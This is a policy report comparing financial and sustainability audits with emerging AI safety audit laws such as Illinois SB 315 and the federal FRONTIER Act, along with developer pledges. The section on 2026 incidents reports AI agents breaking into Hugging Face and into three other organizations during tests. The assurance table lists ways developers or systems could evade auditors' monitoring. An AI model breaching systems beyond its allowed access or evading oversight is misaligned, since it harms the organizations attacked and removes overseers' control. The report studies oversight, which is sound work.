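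The SEC began requiring quarterly reports in 1970, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Rules Could Decrease Reporting Requirements For Public Companies* (2026), but did not require companies to have an accountant review them before filing until 2000. A company must publish the accountant's review report only if it tells investors that a review took place. Investors cannot sue the accountant over that report under section 11 of the 1933 Act, because SEC rules exclude it from the parts of a registration statement that an accountant certifies.

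In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. The new form would contain the same kinds of information as the quarterly one, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). A company that switched would therefore publish one reviewed report a year rather than three. The plan was still a proposal in late November, when four Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

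In management's discussion and analysis, executives explain why sales rose or fell and whether the company has enough cash. Investors may care more about this discussion than last year's balance sheet. The accounting profession published a standard in 1998 for attesting to the discussion, but companies have rarely paid for the service. The risk factors section lists what could go wrong, and lawyers often draft it to protect the company from lawsuits.

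Since December 2023, companies have also had to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, but no auditor gives investors an opinion on whether the report is accurate. If hackers copy the records of two million customers and the company reports 200,000, the auditor may discover the error later, when testing how much money the company has set aside for claims.

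### Unaudited text printed beside the accounts

Under PCAOB standards, the auditor must read the rest of the annual report for material conflicts with the audited accounts but does not have to test it. If the accounts show $40 million in cash and management's discussion gives $55 million, the auditor asks the company to correct whichever figure is wrong. If the discussion is wrong and the company refuses to change it, the auditor can describe the conflict in the audit report, withhold the report or resign.

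The auditor's duty is weaker when a statement is false but does not contradict the accounts. Suppose a company claims it has never lost a customer's data, but the auditor has seen settlement papers from a case over lost customer data. The auditor should raise this with the company and, if that fails, consider objecting in writing and taking legal advice. An auditor who has not seen the papers has no duty to look for them.

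Readers can easily miss these limits because an American audit report names the statements it covers but need not mention the other text. International standards require the auditor to say that they have read this text and are giving no opinion on it.

Underwriters can be liable for the unaudited parts of a registration statement, so they usually ask the company's auditor for a "comfort letter". The auditor checks figures in the statement against the company's records and reports whether anything suggests that the latest quarterly accounts need material changes. Investors do not normally see the letter.

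### The SEC's climate rule

In March 2024 the SEC adopted a rule that would have required larger listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, if material, and to have the figures checked by an outside party. The rule covered Scope 1 emissions, which come from sources the company owns or controls, and Scope 2 emissions, which come from generating the electricity and heat it buys.

The largest companies would have started reporting with their 2026 figures and needed limited assurance from 2029 and reasonable assurance from 2033. Medium-sized companies would have reported from 2028 and needed limited assurance from 2031, with no later move to reasonable assurance. An engineer or other independent expert could have provided the assurance instead of an accountant, and one giving only limited assurance would not have faced section 11 liability.

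Under other parts of the same rule, companies would have reported some of the costs of storms and other severe weather in a note to the accounts, which the auditor would have audited in full. Nobody would have had to attest to a company's description of its climate risks, or to its analysis of how it might fare in a warmer world.

Business groups and others sued, and the SEC suspended the rule in April 2024. The agency stopped defending the rule in March 2025 and on May 29, 2026 proposed to repeal it, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*. Haddad, Nikonov and Strumolo (2026) note in *Why SEC Climate Rule Rescission Wouldn't End Disclosure* that the repeal would also remove the attestation provisions. The repeal was still a proposal when they wrote in July. Companies are therefore ending 2026 without ever having had to comply. They must still disclose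 climate matters that the general rules cover, such as a material loss from a flood, but these disclosures need no separate attestation.

The SEC's main reasons for repeal were that it had lacked the authority to adopt the rule and that the costs outweighed the benefits to investors. Both are objections to making companies publish the figures at all, and would apply even if emissions were as easy to check as cash. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind The Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* reports that Commissioner Mark Uyeda called the rule "a cautionary tale" for financial regulators.

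### Europe removes the second step

Before 2023, EU law required a company's auditor only to check that a sustainability statement existed. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive then required an outside opinion on the contents, which include pollution and working conditions. The first companies published reports under it in 2025, with limited assurance in countries that had put the directive into national law. The European Commission was to adopt standards for reasonable assurance by October 2028 if it found this feasible for auditors and companies.

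The EU began cutting the requirements soon after the first reports. In April 2025 it postponed them by two years for companies that had not yet started reporting, according to Mondaq's *Simplification In Action*. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) then limited them to companies with more than €450 million in turnover and more than 1,000 employees, for financial years starting in 2027 or later. It also removed the plan for reasonable assurance, "to avoid an increase in the costs of assurance".

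The EU still requires limited assurance but has not yet adopted a common standard for it. The Commission now has until July 1, 2027, to do so. It opened a consultation on November 12, 2026, which runs until January 18, according to The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026). Companies had complained about how their reports were checked, and in the 2026 directive the EU acknowledged that the lack of a common standard was part of the problem.

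### California starts without checks

California's SB 253 applies to American companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in the state, whether or not they are listed. The first reports on Scope 1 and 2 greenhouse gas emissions were due on November 10, 2026. For that year, the California Air Resources Board decided not to enforce the law's requirement for limited assurance, according to National Law Review's *California Defers Scope 1 and Scope 2 GHG Reporting Deadline* (2026). A company that was neither collecting the data nor planning to in December 2024 could send a letter saying so instead of a report.

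The board plans to require limited assurance from 2027, but the rule was still at an early stage in July, according to Mondaq's *CARB Workshop For California Climate Disclosure Rule (SB 253)*. The statute raises the requirement to reasonable assurance in 2030.

The day before the first deadline, a federal appeals court refused to block the Scope 1 and 2 requirements. But it found that the law's Scope 3 requirement, which covers indirect emissions such as those of suppliers and customers, probably violates the First Amendment. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) says Scope 3 reports, originally due to begin in 2027, are on hold for the foreseeable future.

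| | SEC climate rule | EU sustainability rules | California SB 253 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker would cover | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | The whole sustainability report | Scope 1 and 2 emissions |
| Limited assurance | Planned from 2029 or 2031 | Required now; narrower scope from financial year 2027 | Waived for 2026, planned from 2027 |
| Reasonable assurance | Planned from 2033 for the largest companies | Dropped in 2026 | Due in 2030 |
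| Position in late 2026 | Never in force | In force, without a common assurance standard | First reports filed, rules for 2027 unfinished |

### Why do some disclosures acquire audits?

Agreed measurement methods and good records partly explain how much assurance an auditor can give. They explain less about why lawmakers require a check at all, and the same question applies to AI developers' safety claims.

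An auditor needs agreed criteria to judge a claim against, and emissions show why. A company that burns a million litres of diesel can work out its Scope 1 emissions from a standard factor of about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide per litre:

1,000,000 × 2.7 = 2,700,000 kilograms, or 2,700 tonnes

Two competent people would get almost the same answer, and a checker could compare the litres with fuel invoices. If the company also buys $10 million of steel, an industry average of one kilogram of emissions per dollar would give 10,000 tonnes of Scope 3 emissions, while a supplier with cleaner furnaces might report 4,000. California's regulators had planned to start with only five of the 15 Scope 3 categories, partly because those had better-established data and methods (Mondaq's *CARB Previews Next Phase Of SB 253*).

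But criteria can also come after the requirement. Congress made audits compulsory in 1933, before accountants had agreed on accounting principles, and the law gave them a reason to hurry. The EU adopted its first sustainability reporting standards in 2023 and was rewriting them in 2026, partly to clarify provisions and favor numbers over narrative. Criteria also don't guarantee an audit. Companies have had a widely used method for calculating emissions, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, since 2001, but no SEC rule in force requires them to have the results checked.

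Auditors can check a company's accounts against records of past events, such as invoices and bank balances, but no comparable records exist for a forecast or a list of risks. In its original 2022 directive, the European Union conceded that even reasonable assurance on forward-looking information would show only that the company had prepared it according to the standards. If a company promises to halve its emissions by 2035, a checker can test whether it has explained its assumptions, but not whether it will succeed.

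Cyberattacks do not fit this explanation, because they have already happened and often leave detailed computer logs. The four-day deadline better explains the lack of an audit, since an investigator may need weeks to find out what the hackers took. An auditor could still check the disclosure later, in time for the annual report, but the SEC does not require it. The accounts do not fit the first explanation neatly either, because auditors give an opinion on them even though they contain estimates about the future, such as how many customers will fail to pay.

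Organised users demanded many of the checks that companies obtained before the law required them. Lenders wanted audits in the 1920s, the New York Stock Exchange asked for them in 1932, and underwriters get comfort letters today. These users could refuse to lend to a company, or to list or sell its securities. Users who can only write to a regulator have less power. The SEC received more than 5,000 comments about half-yearly reporting, and *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports warnings from three bodies representing investment professionals. The SEC has not yet made a decision about half-yearly reporting, but it is trying to repeal its climate disclosure rule even though many large investors had asked for the data.

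Companies can organise too, and they had a good deal of access to officials in Brussels. Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) argue in *By Invitation Only*, a report for the campaign group Transparency International EU, that a narrow set of interests secured the European cuts. They examined officials' meeting records and found that large companies and those with US links were over-represented. These records cannot prove that a meeting changed anyone's mind, and the Commission already had a policy of cutting regulation. Still, dropping reasonable assurance put the cost to companies ahead of the wishes of readers who wanted stronger checks.

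The 1933 Act is best suited to losses that investors can trace to a false statement. Buyers of shares can at least put a figure on their loss. If a company omits 10,000 tonnes of emissions from its report, any damage to the climate is spread over the whole world, and nobody could identify their share of it.

Yet investors can also lose money over statements that nobody has to audit. In January 2004 Royal Dutch Shell admitted that it had overstated its proven oil and gas reserves by about a fifth, and its share price fell sharply. The SEC rewrote its rules on reserves in 2008 but still did not require an independent audit of them. Gujarat required pollution audits even though people living near a factory could hardly trace an illness to one false reading. The possibility of a legal claim may matter more for how auditors behave than for whether the law requires audits. Gujarat's auditors had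 little reason to fear a claim, and they hid most of the violations.

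## Which rules make AI developers have safety disclosures checked?

As of early December 2026, no American law in force requires frontier AI developers to have their safety disclosures audited. Illinois has passed a law that will require such audits from January 2028. California and New York make developers publish safety information and can fine them for lying, but do not require an independent check. A bill in Congress would go further than the Illinois law, but a House committee has yet to act on it. The largest developers have promised outside checks that no law requires.

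### Laws that rely on self-reporting

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Apart from Illinois's audit requirement, the three state laws are very similar, according to DLA Piper (2026). They put the heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a developer must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. With each new model, it must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and states how far outsiders took part in them. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

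Under SB 53, the framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law sets no minimum, so a developer could truthfully write that it uses them only occasionally. If a developer makes a false statement or breaks its own framework, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the state first has to discover the falsehood, and it starts with much the same documents as any other reader. Its best additional sources are probably incident reports and employees, whom SB 53 protects if they report a serious danger.

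*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as trusting developers to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The verification part is so far much less developed than the trust part, and the report concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

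Early versions of both laws required audits, but the requirement was removed before they passed. California's legislature had approved annual audits in 2024 in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. An early version of SB 53 required annual audits from 2030, but its sponsor removed them shortly before the final vote in September 2025. New York's bill also required a yearly audit at first, but this was dropped before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025.

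The most likely reason is that the sponsors wanted bills that developers would tolerate and governors would sign. It is less certain that the audits were the obstacle, since Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047 was that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to an outside check. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside testing if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The results go into a report for the EU's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.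 The act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's evaluators test the model itself, while an auditor of compliance with a framework checks whether the developer followed the framework's procedures. The evaluators' results are better evidence about the model, but they do not show whether the rest of the developer's safety report is true.

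### The Illinois audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every large frontier developer to hire a third party for an independent audit each year. California and New York law have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, MeriTalk SLG reports.

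The auditor must check compliance with section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to publish a framework, follow it, and report on its new models. The developer must also regularly summarize for the state any assessed risks from models it uses internally, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, the auditor must therefore consider whether the developer's public claims are true, as well as whether it published the right documents.

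The audit does not cover the duty to report safety incidents, which is in section 15. A developer that hid an incident from the state would break the law, but its auditor would not have to look for the missing report. The auditor would still check whether the developer had followed its own incident response procedure, because the framework has to include one.

The Act requires the auditor to check whether a developer followed its own framework, but not whether the framework is strict enough. Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that enables at least 50% of untrained testers to complete a dangerous laboratory task. It can release a model that enables 40% to succeed and still get a clean report. A second developer sets its limit at 10% and releases a model that enables 12% to succeed. The second model is much safer on this measure, but the auditor must report that its developer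 broke its framework.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois will not license auditors or inspect their work. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although critics doubt that such standards exist for AI safety.

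The Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result. A developer therefore can't offer a bonus for a clean report, but it can still put pressure on the auditor, as happened with Gujarat's pollution auditors, because it can hire someone else the next year if it dislikes the report. The Act doesn't make clear whether an auditor that sells the developer other services has a financial interest in the developer.

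The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict notes and copies. If someone later questions the audit, the auditor may have trouble showing what evidence it relied on.

The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviation. It must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the authority to carry it out. It must also describe the audit's methods, name the people who did the work and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Readers would learn far more about how the auditor reached its conclusion than they do from a standard opinion on a company's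 accounts.

The statute does not require developers to share full audit reports with the state, although National Law Review writes that it does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials who ask for access to the report are also entitled only to a redacted version.

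The developer makes the redactions itself and can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. An official who suspects that a redaction hides a failed safety test may need a lawsuit to find out.

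The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Nobody yet knows what these audits will cost. If one cost $4 million a year, a developer that skipped three in a row would save $12 million and pay at most

1 + 3 + 3 = 7 million dollars

in fines. A large company would probably comply anyway, because its customers and the press would notice an open breach of the law. But the fine alone might not make compliance worthwhile. The Act has no penalty for an auditor that does careless work, and it gives people harmed by a false report no new right to sue.

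The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year before the audits begin. It sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. Developers will be able to comply with a federal law instead, but only if the state finds that the federal law requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter.

### Regulating auditors without requiring an audit

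Two California bills addressed the auditors, but neither would have required AI developers to hire one. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and a developer that obtained it would have gained some protection if people harmed by the model sued. AB 1405 would have required auditors of AI systems more generally to enroll with the state and follow rules on independence.

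Illinois requires an audit but does not regulate the auditors. The California bills, which would regulate auditors but leave audits optional, follow the order in which American accounting developed, since states were already licensing accountants when Congress made audits compulsory. But rules for auditors achieve little if developers do not want to hire any.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require audits and license the auditors of the biggest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23.

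A "large" developer would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its framework. Much of the audit provision matches the Illinois law almost word for word, including the ban on tying the fee to the result. The auditor would have access to the developer's staff, systems and documents. But the audit would cover only compliance with the framework, so the auditor would not have to consider whether the developer's other public statements about risk were true.

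A "very large" developer would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards were good enough. In the earlier example, the IVO could object to a 50% limit even if the developer had never exceeded it. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is hard to measure.

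| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: annual audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which frontier developers | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years |
| What the outsider checks | Compliance with the Act's section on frameworks and public statements | Compliance with the framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
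| Who checks | An unlicensed auditor that the developer hires | An unlicensed auditor that the developer hires | A licensed organization that the developer hires |
| How often | Every year | Every year | At least every six months |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| When it starts | January 2028 | One year after the bill becomes law | One year after the first suitable IVO gets a license |

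The thresholds would cover different companies. A start-up that had earned $60 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois. A company with $600 million in revenue last year and only $800 million in AI spending over three years would need one in Illinois but not under the federal bill.

The federal penalties are much heavier because each day counts as a separate violation. If a developer were 90 days late hiring its first auditor, Illinois could fine it at most $1 million, while the federal government could seek up to $90 million.

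An IVO would have stronger reasons than an Illinois auditor to report bad news. It would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The Secretary could then suspend the model, and a developer that defied the order would face fines of up to $10 million a day.

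The IVO could also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. It could keep the license by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. In DeAngelo's terms, the bill would punish an IVO for failing to find a problem or failing to report it.

One weakness of these incentives is that the developer would still choose which IVO to hire. Each license applicant would propose its own tests and methods, and the Commerce Department would decide whether they were good enough. Some approved tests would presumably be easier to pass than others, and developers would have an incentive to hire IVOs that used them. The department could limit this by setting high minimum requirements for all assessments.

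The bill also gives officials more access to redacted material than the Illinois law does. Both direct developers to send officials a redacted copy of the annual audit report, but a general clause in the bill also requires anyone who redacts a published document to send the Commerce Department the full version. Together, these provisions seem to give the department the whole report.

The department may not be able to make good use of it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an article on the forum LessWrong, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". An earlier draft of the bill gave the work to the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with $300 million over three years. The introduced version relies on a new under secretary instead. The article also notes that this official could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so if better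 methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with less computing power, covering that company would require a new law.

### The bill's progress in Congress

The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought his AI bills could be combined for a floor vote in December. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party auditing.

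OpenAI was one of those developers. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, backed parts of the bill on September 15. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal audit requirement. The endorsement is a smaller concession than it might seem, because OpenAI already faces an audit in Illinois and the bill would replace the state laws on frontier AI with one national standard.

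As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, third-party audits or incident reports. This is its most disputed part, and Trahan's office says it targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. Obernolte wanted to avoid a "patchwork of state regulations", according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The bill would give companies one set of rules, but it would also free any developer below its spending thresholds from the audit that Illinois now requires.

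Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Trahan is now rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

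Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so this one will have to be reintroduced in January unless the House acts very soon. Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, to take over the committee that month. The Democrats' 56 Senate seats are still four short of the 60 votes that most contested bills need.

### What developers have promised

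On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow frontier development. He committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this.

On September 29, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee, much as Congress required of public companies in 2002. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Five days after the signing, he chose Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

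Most outside checks on developers so far have been tests of particular models or investigations after something went wrong. CAISI was already working voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved when they attacked another company in July, which gave the public an account from outside OpenAI. But investigating one incident can't replace a regular audit, because the investigation begins only after people know that something is wrong.

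State law could make some of these promises enforceable, and therefore much harder to drop than a promise made in an essay or at a signing ceremony. In California, a developer must follow its published framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it does not. If Anthropic wrote its embedded evaluators into its framework, it could lawfully remove them only by changing the framework and publishing the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. Under the Illinois law, an outside auditor would also have to check whether the evaluators were in place.

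### Did it take a scandal?

The main incidents of 2026 came to light in July. From July 11 to 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, some as early as April.

| Date in 2026 | Step toward outside checks |
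|---|---|
| May 29 | Illinois legislature completes SB 315 |
| June 4 | Obernolte and Trahan publish a draft federal bill with audits every six months |
| July 6 | Governor JB Pritzker signs SB 315 |
| **July 16** | **Hugging Face discloses the attack** |
| July 23 | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| **July 30** | **Anthropic discloses three breaches** |
| September 12 | Anthropic promises embedded evaluators |
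| September 15 | OpenAI backs parts of the FRONTIER Act |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House accord |

Illinois passed SB 315 without a scandal to prompt it. The legislature finished the bill six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor Pritzker signed it five days before the attack began. (Latham & Watkins date the signature to July 7, which doesn't change the point.) By April, another Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, also provided for third-party audits of large frontier developers.

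The proposal for federal audits also predates the incidents, although the FRONTIER Act appeared a week after Hugging Face's announcement. The June draft already required developers to hire licensed auditors with full access to their records, staff and systems. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the time that those auditors would judge both whether a framework was adequate and whether the developer had followed it. The attack may have made Obernolte and Trahan more willing to press ahead.

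Still, without a scandal, lawmakers made limited progress toward requiring audits. Of the three state legislatures that considered annual audits from 2024 to 2026, California's passed a requirement that the governor vetoed, then left audits out of its next bill. New York's also dropped them. Illinois's kept them but delayed them until 2028, with small fines and no supervision of auditors. Three states are too few to prove anything, but the pattern fits the idea that a legislature can require audits without a scandal if the requirement is mild.

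The incidents had a clearer effect on what people wanted from the rules. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked for language on containing AI models to be added to the FRONTIER Act and for a committee vote in September (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The attack on Hugging Face also exposed a gap in the Illinois law, which requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack would probably not have qualified on that ground. The FRONTIER Act as introduced covers any loss of control.

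The companies' own promises all came after July. The incidents surely helped prompt them, but by then OpenAI and Anthropic already faced compulsory audits in Illinois, and Congress was considering more. A company that expects regulation has good reason to volunteer for a version it can accept. The accord also came five weeks before an election. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice.

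The incidents have not yet led to a federal law. In 2002 President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act 35 days after WorldCom announced its false accounts. On December 1, 138 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, the FRONTIER Act's drafters were still negotiating its text.

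## How far does an AI safety audit resemble a financial audit?

An auditor can check whether an AI developer ran a safety test or followed its own rules much as a financial auditor checks a payment. The resemblance is much weaker when the auditor has to assess the developer's prediction that its model will not cause serious harm. AI auditors also have few agreed standards, and they depend on developers for access even when they charge no fee. The people who would suffer most from a bad audit may never have heard of the developer.

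| | Financial audit | AI safety audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | Past transactions and balances, with some estimates | Test results, compliance with procedures and predictions of risk |
| Criteria | Published accounting principles | Mostly the developer's own framework |
| Evidence | Company records, which banks and customers can confirm | Tests of the model, and records that the developer holds |
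| How long a finding lasts | A year-end balance stays true of that date | Until the developer changes the model or its safeguards |
| Supply of auditors | A large licensed profession | A few hundred specialists |
| Who pays | The company | The developer or charitable donors |
| Who relies on it | Shareholders and lenders | Customers, insurers, governments and the public |
| Who can sue | Investors, under federal law | Illinois's audit law gives victims no new right to |

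### What an auditor could confirm in a system card

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what risks they found. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, compare system cards to financial statements and a developer's safety measures to internal controls. But a system card can put a plain fact next to a bold prediction. Take an invented card with three claims:

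- "We gave the released model 100 hacking tasks, and it completed 31."
- "Our safety committee reviewed the results before approving the release, as our framework requires."
- "This model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development."

The wording about weapons is a sample safety claim from the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on how the forum's member companies use outside assessors.

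To check the hacking result, an auditor would read the test logs, confirm that customers received the tested model, and run the tasks again. The rerun might not give 31, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the model has an independent 31% chance of completing each task, it will complete 35 or more in about 22% of reruns. That would matter if the developer had promised extra safeguards at 35. The auditor could run the tasks many times to measure the model's average score, and give reasonable assurance that the developer ran the test and reported the result fairly.

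This opinion would not establish whether the tasks measure the ability to attack real computers. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that reviewers ask whether such exercises test offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. Financial auditors seldom have to ask whether a bank balance is a valid measure of cash.

Checking the committee's approval is much like auditing internal controls. The auditor would compare the date of the approval with the date of the results, read the minutes and ask staff how the committee really decided. The auditor could then give the opinion that the developer followed its release procedure for this model. If the framework required only a meeting, the developer could receive that opinion even if the committee approved every model in five minutes.

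An accountant would probably refuse to attest to the claim about weapons as it stands, because competent biologists could disagree about what "meaningfully" means. An outsider could still examine the argument for it, in what the Frontier Model Forum calls a holistic review. The assessor follows the developer's reasoning from the test results to the conclusion, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. The assessor's opinion might be that the evidence supports the conclusion as long as the safeguards stay in place and nobody finds a much better way to draw out the model's abilities.

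Financial auditors accept some predictions too, such as how many customers will fail to pay. But a company with 10,000 customers can base that prediction on years of bad debts, and no developer has a comparable record of weapons attacks. More testing helps only up to a point, because the model may be able to do worse than anything testers find. An auditor could honestly give something like limited assurance on the weapons claim and reasonable assurance on the test result and the committee's approval, a difference that a single opinion on the whole card would hide.

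### Criteria, records and changing models

For financial audits, the Financial Accounting Standards Board sets accounting principles and the PCAOB sets auditing standards, both under SEC supervision, as NTIA explains. AI has the beginnings of auditing standards but hardly any equivalent of accounting principles. The AI Evaluator Forum, which several evaluation organizations founded in December 2025, has published a first standard on how evaluators should work, including on access and conflicts of interest. But evaluators and developers still disagree about what makes a capability dangerous.

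An auditor has to rely heavily on the developer's own framework, which is rather like auditing a company against accounting rules it wrote itself. The White House accord of September 2026 also lacks an outside standard. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomed the accord, asked which agency or document would determine whether a company's internal controls were "robust".

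An AI auditor can test the model again, which gives it better evidence in one respect than a financial auditor, who cannot rerun last year's sales. Records are more of a problem, because the developer holds nearly all of them. A financial auditor can check a client's records with its bank, but an AI auditor has few outside sources that are as useful. The nearest equivalent may be a cloud company that rents chips to the developer, which could confirm how much computing power the developer used. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to track computing power because a large unexplained amount could mean that the developer had trained a model it did not disclose.

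Findings about a model also go out of date quickly. If an audit correctly finds that a company had $40 million in the bank on December 31, that finding stays true whatever the company spends in January. But a developer can make an earlier safety finding misleading without changing the model itself, by changing its instructions, relaxing a filter or connecting it to a new tool. Brundage and colleagues think this could happen within days or weeks.

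Under one proposal, each finding would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changes. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, review new releases as they happened, and use software to watch for changes in the model's behavior. This would work for changes that software can detect, but auditors would still have to agree on how big a change must be before a finding lapses.

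An accurate audit of one model can also mislead readers about the company as a whole. A developer may have a public model with strong safeguards and a more dangerous model that only its staff can use. Auditing only the public model would miss the more dangerous one, just as an audit of Enron that left out its partnerships would have missed the debt they held.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both must be based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. California and New York law do not cover the social harms.

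The proposal divides audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs below are its loose estimates, and the dates are its forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
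| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the model's inner workings; samples of logs; decision records; staff interviews | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; authority to examine any decision | Tampering with the auditor's own monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
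| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus surprise inspections and tests of the chips | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every developer whose models are within a year of the best available, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. They suggest AAL-4 for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other was trying to cheat.

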